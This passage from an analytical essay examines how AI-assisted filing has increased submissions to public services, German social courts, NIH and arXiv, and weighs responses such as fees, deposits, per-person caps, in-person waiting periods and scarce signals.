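The evidence on public services is broader but weaker. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for "agentic flooding", a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI and strains the service. They searched for cases in 12 countries using language models and checked the results by hand. A case counted only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that requests had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who blamed AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions.

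In 87 percent of these cases, people used AI to write text and did everything else themselves. Requests became longer or more complicated in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent. The strain so far is moderate, mostly overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets. The more serious cases included objections to property valuations in the Netherlands and civil claims in Britain and South Korea. In these, a successful request is worth money or obliges officials to act, and the services had relied on friction to keep the numbers down. But officials may simply be more likely to notice and report trouble in services like these.

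Schmitz and colleagues say their data can't support causal claims. The dataset includes only cases where somebody blamed AI, so it can't show whether the blame is justified. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of those surges began before ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any explanation other than AI would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently, but the officials may not be independent, since they read the same news about AI.

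A few cases involve fraud, such as AI-generated medical certificates in disability benefit claims in Brazil. Shops that give refunds based on a photograph face a similar problem, because an image generator can add a crack to a picture of an undamaged mug. Some sellers have reported such claims, but it is unclear how common they are.

### Germany's social courts

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, pensions and health insurance, are among the most serious examples in the dataset. Schmitz and colleagues cite a press report that some of these courts received 55 percent more cases in 2025 and largely blamed AI. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. The German judges' association NRV (2026) describes AI-written submissions as partly irrelevant and sometimes false, and points out that judges still have to examine them carefully.

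The 55 percent figure is not typical of Germany. Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026) reports a rise of almost 20 percent across the seven social courts in the state of Hesse, after years of decline, and says the increase continued into early 2026. In North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, new suits rose by 9.3 percent to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). The same courts received more suits in 2018 (89,384), when chatbots could not have been the cause.

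Applications for urgent rulings jumped at the court in Duisburg, in the same state, especially in the second half of 2025. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court's president writes that much points to litigants' use of AI as the main reason. Even so, the court's backlog grew by only 4.4 percent, and its cases took 13.65 months on average, down from 14.8 the year before. Those results are hard to call a failure, but average duration can be slow to reflect delays. If it counts only finished cases, as such figures usually do, a new case stuck in the queue doesn't affect it yet. Across North Rhine-Westphalia, the social courts closed 5 percent fewer suits in 2025 than in 2024, and the number still waiting rose for the first time since 2020.

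## Replacing lost friction and other responses

Where an institution needs friction, Mowshowitz suggests an alternative friction, meaning a burden or limit chosen deliberately to replace the one that disappeared, rather than a return to the old paperwork. He warns against treating the scale as a yes-or-no question, because people have to decide how easy an activity should be as well as whether to allow it. He sees nothing hypocritical in tolerating something only while it stays annoying enough. If nobody can keep an activity at level 1 without it sliding to level 0, he is willing to put it at level 2. On this view, a planning office could welcome objections from neighbours and refuse ones that software files automatically.

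As with vices, Mowshowitz prefers a payment to wasted time, because someone else can then spend the money. If friction can't be a payment, he would like it to serve a necessary purpose, as when an office asks for documents it needs anyway.

### Fees and deposits

In the invented claims office, a fee can save much of the effort that friction used to waste. With AI, filing takes effort worth 5, while a strong claim is worth 180 on average and a weak one 20. If the office charges 30 per claim, the fee and effort add up to 35, so the 900 people with weak claims don't file. The 100 with strong claims still gain 145 each on average. Together they put in effort worth 500 and pay the office 3,000, which it can use to hear claims. Under the old friction, they put in effort worth 5,000, which benefited nobody.

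A deposit of 30, which the office returns if the claim succeeds, is easier on people with strong claims. They lose it one time in ten, so it costs them 3 on average. It costs people with weak claims 27 on average, which is still enough to deter them.

The two charges would affect small claims differently. Someone with a 90 percent chance of winning 30 can expect 27, and wouldn't pay a fee of 30 to get it. The same person would leave a deposit, because the deposit and the effort together cost only 8 on average. But a deposit separates strong claims from weak ones well only if people can judge their own chances, and it won't deter someone whose chatbot has convinced them that a hopeless case is a good one.

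Like the old friction, both charges also keep out the 90 weak claims that would have succeeded.

### Who can afford to pay

A charge of 30 is trivial for a company but may be a lot for someone waiting for a benefit. A deposit has the same problem, since the claimant has to find the money before getting it back. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) proposes a way to limit AI-assisted submissions to institutions such as patent offices and journals. Naito argues that a fee high enough to restrain the richest submitters would exclude many others. Anyone who expects to earn more than the fee from each submission can keep paying it.

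The old friction wasn't fair either. According to Schmitz and colleagues, friction in public services disproportionately deters people who are poorer, less confident with digital tools or otherwise vulnerable. AI could remove some of that burden, but a new fee could bring it back in another form.

Exemptions would help, and the claims office could handle the extra claims because a fee of 30 leaves half of its 200 hearings unused. If it exempted the poorest tenth of potential claimants, and they had the same mix of strong and weak claims as everyone else, another 90 weak claims would come in. The office could hear all 190 claims, and nine more people would win. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay suggested fines that quadruple with each repeat offence, from $20 to $80 to $320, and fall again over time. A filing fee could work the same way, with the first claim free and later ones increasingly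 expensive.

In many places, though, the law forbids charging people to apply for welfare, so some offices will need limits that don't involve money.

### Caps on each person

A cap limits how many submissions one person can make. It restricts heavy users, however good their submissions are, and barely affects occasional users. It works only if the institution can verify identities, since otherwise people can open more accounts. It also doesn't help when the extra submissions come from many different people, as in the claims office, where 1,000 people file one claim each.

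The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, may have run into this problem. From September 25, 2025, it limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, with exemptions for training grants and a few others, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*. When it announced the policy, NIH said that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 applications, but that relatively few averaged more than six a year. The cap could therefore stop the extreme cases without reducing the total much.

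The total number of applications to NIH has kept rising. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 funding round and more than 35,000 for January 2027, excluding those from small businesses. Most review panels now discuss 30 to 35 percent of applications instead of about half. The notice doesn't mention AI, and NIH first cut back discussion because a 2025 lapse in government funding had made panels miss meetings, so these figures can't show how much of the load comes from AI.

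arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, has tried four kinds of friction in a year. In late 2025, its computer science section began to require proof of peer review for review articles and position papers. The Decoder reports that arXiv considered many of the review articles little more than annotated bibliographies. In January 2026, it began requiring first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

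In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI writing, such as invented references. As with a deposit, careful authors lose nothing. But a ban deters people only if they expect arXiv to catch them, and Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes research integrity experts who doubt that anyone can enforce the rule at scale.

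The fourth measure was a cap of two submissions a month, which began on October 1, 2026. Boboris (2026) announced it for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calling it a "stopgap". Monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 percent more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3 percent a month over the previous two years. The cap had no visible effect on the total, though one month is a short test. The limit applies to whoever submits the paper and not to all its authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns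 submitting.

arXiv's limit applies equally to fast, careful researchers and people who post filler, and even rejected papers count towards it. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who uses AI, objects that arXiv has tied the pace of published science to the hours its volunteer moderators can spare.

If each verified person is limited to two submissions, better AI can't give them a third, but it can help them put more into each one. Naito expects this to happen wherever institutions limit only the number of submissions. Patent applicants did something similar after the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, making fewer claims but keeping the same breadth of protection.

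Naito therefore proposes scoring submissions on things software can count, such as pages, claims and references, and making those with high scores harder to file. In simulations, the cap and the score together delayed the overload of reviewers by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewing capacity. Naito had to assume the growth rates and how long the score would work, and thinks applicants with AI might learn to game the score within a year or two. The cap is more robust, since it never did worse in the simulations than adding capacity alone, as long as running it took no resources away from reviewing.

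Courts would find a cap much harder to justify, because people have a right to bring a case. Some courts already require "vexatious" litigants, who repeatedly bring baseless cases, to get a judge's permission before filing another case without a lawyer. But a judge has to spend time on each request.

### Waiting and turning up in person

Frischmann and Benesch discuss short delays before a social media post appears, and argue that American free speech law leaves room for such rules if they apply regardless of what the post says. A delay like this may make someone think twice, but it won't do much against a flood of automated posts, because software can wait on a thousand posts at once.

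Under Naito's waiting period, anyone who exceeds the cap, or whose submission scores too high, has to wait in person at an office that checks their identity at the start and the end. They then receive a passcode for one submission. If the basic wait is two hours, a submission with eight times the allowed score requires sixteen. Someone can generate 100,000 drafts with a language model for almost nothing, but filing them all this way would take 100,000 separate waits.

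AI can't do the waiting, though a company can hire people to do it. The wait also won't deter anyone with enough at stake. If someone whose time is worth 30 an hour expects a submission to earn 10,000 and has to wait twice the basic period, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter them.

Mowshowitz wants to avoid this sort of friction. In the claims office, a wait that each person would value at 30 in lost time would deter the same weak claims as the fee. But the 100 people with strong claims would lose time worth 3,000 in total, and the office would receive nothing. Naito defends the scheme on the grounds that everyone has the same number of hours, while wealth varies enormously. But an afternoon in a waiting room is harder for someone who is disabled, lives far away or loses pay by going. Naito recognises these problems and doesn't recommend the scheme as it stands, presenting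 it mainly as proof that a limit can resist automation without using money or judging content. Where an office can check incomes, a fee with exemptions looks better, since it can do much of the same sorting with far less waste.

### Signals that stay scarce

Employers can also look for signals that AI can't mass-produce. In a column for Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler suggests that applicants meet current employees for coffee or offer to interview in person. An applicant can send hundreds of tailored letters in an afternoon but can meet only a few employees for coffee. These meetings show interest in the job and, unlike an idle wait, can be useful to both sides. They also favour people who live nearby and can take time off.

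In a later column for Knowledge at Wharton, Kessler points out that recommendations, by contrast, were never hard to write, and that many referees use a template. They are informative because referees who praise weak candidates lose credibility, so it doesn't matter if AI writes the letter.

Kessler and Sara Heller tested the value of reference letters with young people who had held summer jobs through a New York City programme. They randomly chose who could receive a letter from a supervisor, provided the supervisor thought the person deserved one. Kessler estimates that receiving a letter raised earnings by 4.9 percent over four years. But when the researchers invited some participants to apply for another job, only 41 percent of those with a letter included it. Some people evidently miss out because they don't realise how much a reference can help. Others have nobody to ask, and arXiv's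 endorsement rule creates the same problem for researchers outside established circles.

Rules can also keep a signal scarce. Economists looking for academic jobs in the United States can have their professional association tell two employers that they are especially interested. Sending these signals takes almost no effort, but AI can't give a candidate a third. A signal shows interest but not ability, and the system requires one organisation to count signals across the whole market.

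### What governments have done

Governments have mostly made small changes so far. Schmitz and colleagues found an explicit response in 56 percent of their 84 cases of possible flooding. Governments introduced AI tools in 25 percent of the cases, added friction in 17 percent and redesigned part of the service in 15 percent. British planners used AI to analyse public comments, and Brazil used it to detect fake medical certificates. Japan blocked some submissions to a public consultation by IP address, while Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. South Korea added a way to check whether case numbers were genuine.

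Schmitz and colleagues didn't measure how well these responses worked. They expect friction to be enough in most cases because it was enough in earlier surges, and it is by far the fastest option. An agency that already takes payments can raise a fee quickly. But the fee also makes the service harder to use for people who need it, and it doesn't shorten a 4,000-page submission. Some kinds of friction also become less effective over time, as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, already have.

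Governments could instead pay less for successful claims or fine people for unsuccessful ones. Better AI wouldn't get around these measures, but legislators would usually have to approve them, and cutting benefits may defeat the purpose of the service. Governments might have to consider cuts even if offices can handle the paperwork. Britain's welfare department, for example, bases its budgets on past claim numbers, so a rise in valid claims would cost more than it had planned for.

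The alternative is to handle more requests. Naito calculates that if the work grows by 30 percent a year, doubling an institution's capacity absorbs only 2.6 years of growth. That assumes capacity then stays the same, which is too pessimistic if AI can do more of the reviewing each year. For now, most government AI tools handle a single step and often cannot legally make the decision.

Redesign could go much further. An agency whose records show who qualifies for a benefit can pay those people without an application. In Mowshowitz's terms, the benefit moves to level 0, and there are no forms left for AI to fill in. But this needs several agencies to cooperate and often needs new laws, so it can take years.

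Schmitz and colleagues therefore fear that governments will keep resorting to friction because nothing else will be ready when a surge arrives. They recommend that governments check now which services are most exposed and which responses are legal, and build digital identity into the most exposed services. An agency could then enforce a per-person cap and fill in details it already holds, which would make forms easier for people entitled to the benefit. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though the quality varies widely. Digital identity also creates a record of who applied for what. Naito proposes that institutions keep that record under a pseudonym, only for as long as audits require, and never share it with one another.
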